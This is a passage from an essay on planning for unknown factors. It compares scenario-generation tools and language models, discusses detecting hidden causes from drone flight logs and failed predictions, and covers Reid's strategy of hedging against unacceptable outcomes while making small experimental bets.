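Polyscene recombines what its users already know, so it can't add dimensions by itself. Abdelwahed and colleagues acknowledge that its scenarios can't include events the analyst has not defined. In the conflict model, every event is an action by one of the six countries, so an armed group can't start a war and an epidemic can't damage an economy. The program may still reach the right outcome through a different sequence of events, which is often enough to test an option.

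### IBM's system and language models

IBM's Scenario Planning Advisor also generates chains of events. Abdelwahed and colleagues explain that it scores each chain using estimated likelihoods and then groups similar chains into scenarios. This may help an analyst decide which futures to examine first, but it favors familiar ones. Polyscene does not rank its stories by likelihood. Both systems search among events that someone has already described, so a better search won't uncover an event that nobody entered.

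Language models don't need a list of permitted events. If the agency asked a model what could stop a medical drone, it might well mention eagles, because people have written about eagles attacking drones. It could therefore suggest a dimension that is already documented but new to the agency, and perhaps to every expert on its panel.

Abdelwahed and colleagues note that scenarios written by language models read smoothly but are often inconsistent, and that invented facts make them less credible. This is a serious problem if the agency wants a finished scenario, but less so if it only wants suggestions to check. Checking them could still take a long time. If a model proposes 1,000 factors and five are critical, someone has to find those five, and the agency's simulator can test only factors it already contains.

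A program could also look for a missing dimension in the results of real flights. Suppose 20 flights take place in the same recorded weather with the same load, and three fail. Some unlisted factor, or chance, must explain the difference. If all three failures happened in spring, a program that searched the flight logs could identify the date as a possible factor. The engineers would then know when to send someone to look for the cause, though the program could not identify eagles from the logs.

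This works only if the missing factor varies during the flights and leaves some trace in the logs. An ordinary simulator doesn't include eagles, so the agency needs real flights. If something unlisted affects one day in ten, 30 flights on randomly chosen days have a 96% chance of encountering it at least once. A program can then find a dimension that nobody had listed, which is closer to what Pincombe wanted than recombining known ones.

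### Looking for signs of failure

Planners can also prepare for an unknown factor without identifying it first. Pincombe thinks most errors come from ignoring disconfirming information or not looking for it. In the case of HMS Glorious, for example, a patrol aircraft's crew would not have needed to guess what was coming. From an aircraft at 1,000 metres, a person can see about 70 miles across the sea on a clear day. According to Doyle, the gun crew estimated the range to the German ships at 18 miles.

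The Navy also failed to notice that the three ships had sunk. Weir reports that it kept radioing orders to them until the Germans announced their victory. If somebody had taken the lack of replies as evidence that the ships might not be safe, the search for survivors might have started sooner. But the silence was ambiguous, because ships at sea often kept radio silence to avoid giving away their position.

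The relief agency can check its plan by predicting something it can measure, such as how much charge the battery will have left at the end of each flight. It could make this estimate before takeoff. A large error would suggest that something is wrong, whether the cause is ice, a damaged motor or an eagle. If the agency makes 20 flights a day and investigates errors that chance alone would produce on one flight in 100, it will have a false alarm about every five days. That is probably acceptable, but investigating smaller errors as well could leave the staff with no time for deliveries.

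The evidence also has to be capable of showing that the plan is wrong. Reid points out that military deception relies on confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that supports what one already believes. An enemy who knows what a commander expects can supply false evidence that confirms it.

### Hedges and affordable bets

Some failures give no warning, so Reid wants organisations to protect themselves against unacceptable outcomes first, then spend what they can afford to lose on opportunities that may occasionally bring large returns. He developed the idea from Keynes, who observed that investors hold more cash when they doubt future returns.

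Suppose the agency has 100 units to spend, and the outcome it can't accept is a village running out of insulin. It could spend 80 on storing insulin in the villages before the floods and keeping boats ready. Both measures help no matter what grounds the drones. It could put 5 units into each of four experimental drone projects. If each has a 10% chance of saving the agency 60 units, the four cost 20 units and save 24 on average. There is a 66% chance that all four will fail, but the agency can survive that.

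Now suppose the agency spends everything on a drone service that works very well in 95% of years and fails disastrously in the rest. If one disaster would end the programme, it has only a 36% chance of lasting 20 years. Reid argues that average performance is irrelevant if an organisation can't withstand the first failure.

The two parts also need different evidence. The agency assumes that its protection works and looks for signs that it doesn't, such as a broken refrigerator. It assumes that each experiment will fail and looks for signs of success. Reid says that evidence that the protection works is irrelevant. This is too strong, because a refrigerator could warm up during a deliberate power cut, and if it stays cold, that is relevant evidence.

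He suggests that autonomous machines could help with both parts, because losing a machine can be bearable where losing a crew would not be. But if a drone is too expensive to lose, the agency will be reluctant to send it anywhere dangerous, and much of its advantage disappears.

Reid's approach still requires people to decide which outcomes are unacceptable, but there are usually far fewer of these than possible causes. The agency may not know what will cut off a village, but it can work out how many days the insulin there will last. Reid suggests that an organisation's sensitivity to failure may be stable enough to learn from data even when its surroundings aren't. He doesn't test this, but the insulin example makes it plausible.

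Hidden factors can also make the protection fail. Insulin has to stay cool, and a flood that stops deliveries may also cut the electricity to the village refrigerators. The agency could add solar panels or cool boxes, but every extra safeguard leaves less for its experiments. If it tried to protect itself against every outcome it disliked, it could easily spend all 100 units on protection.
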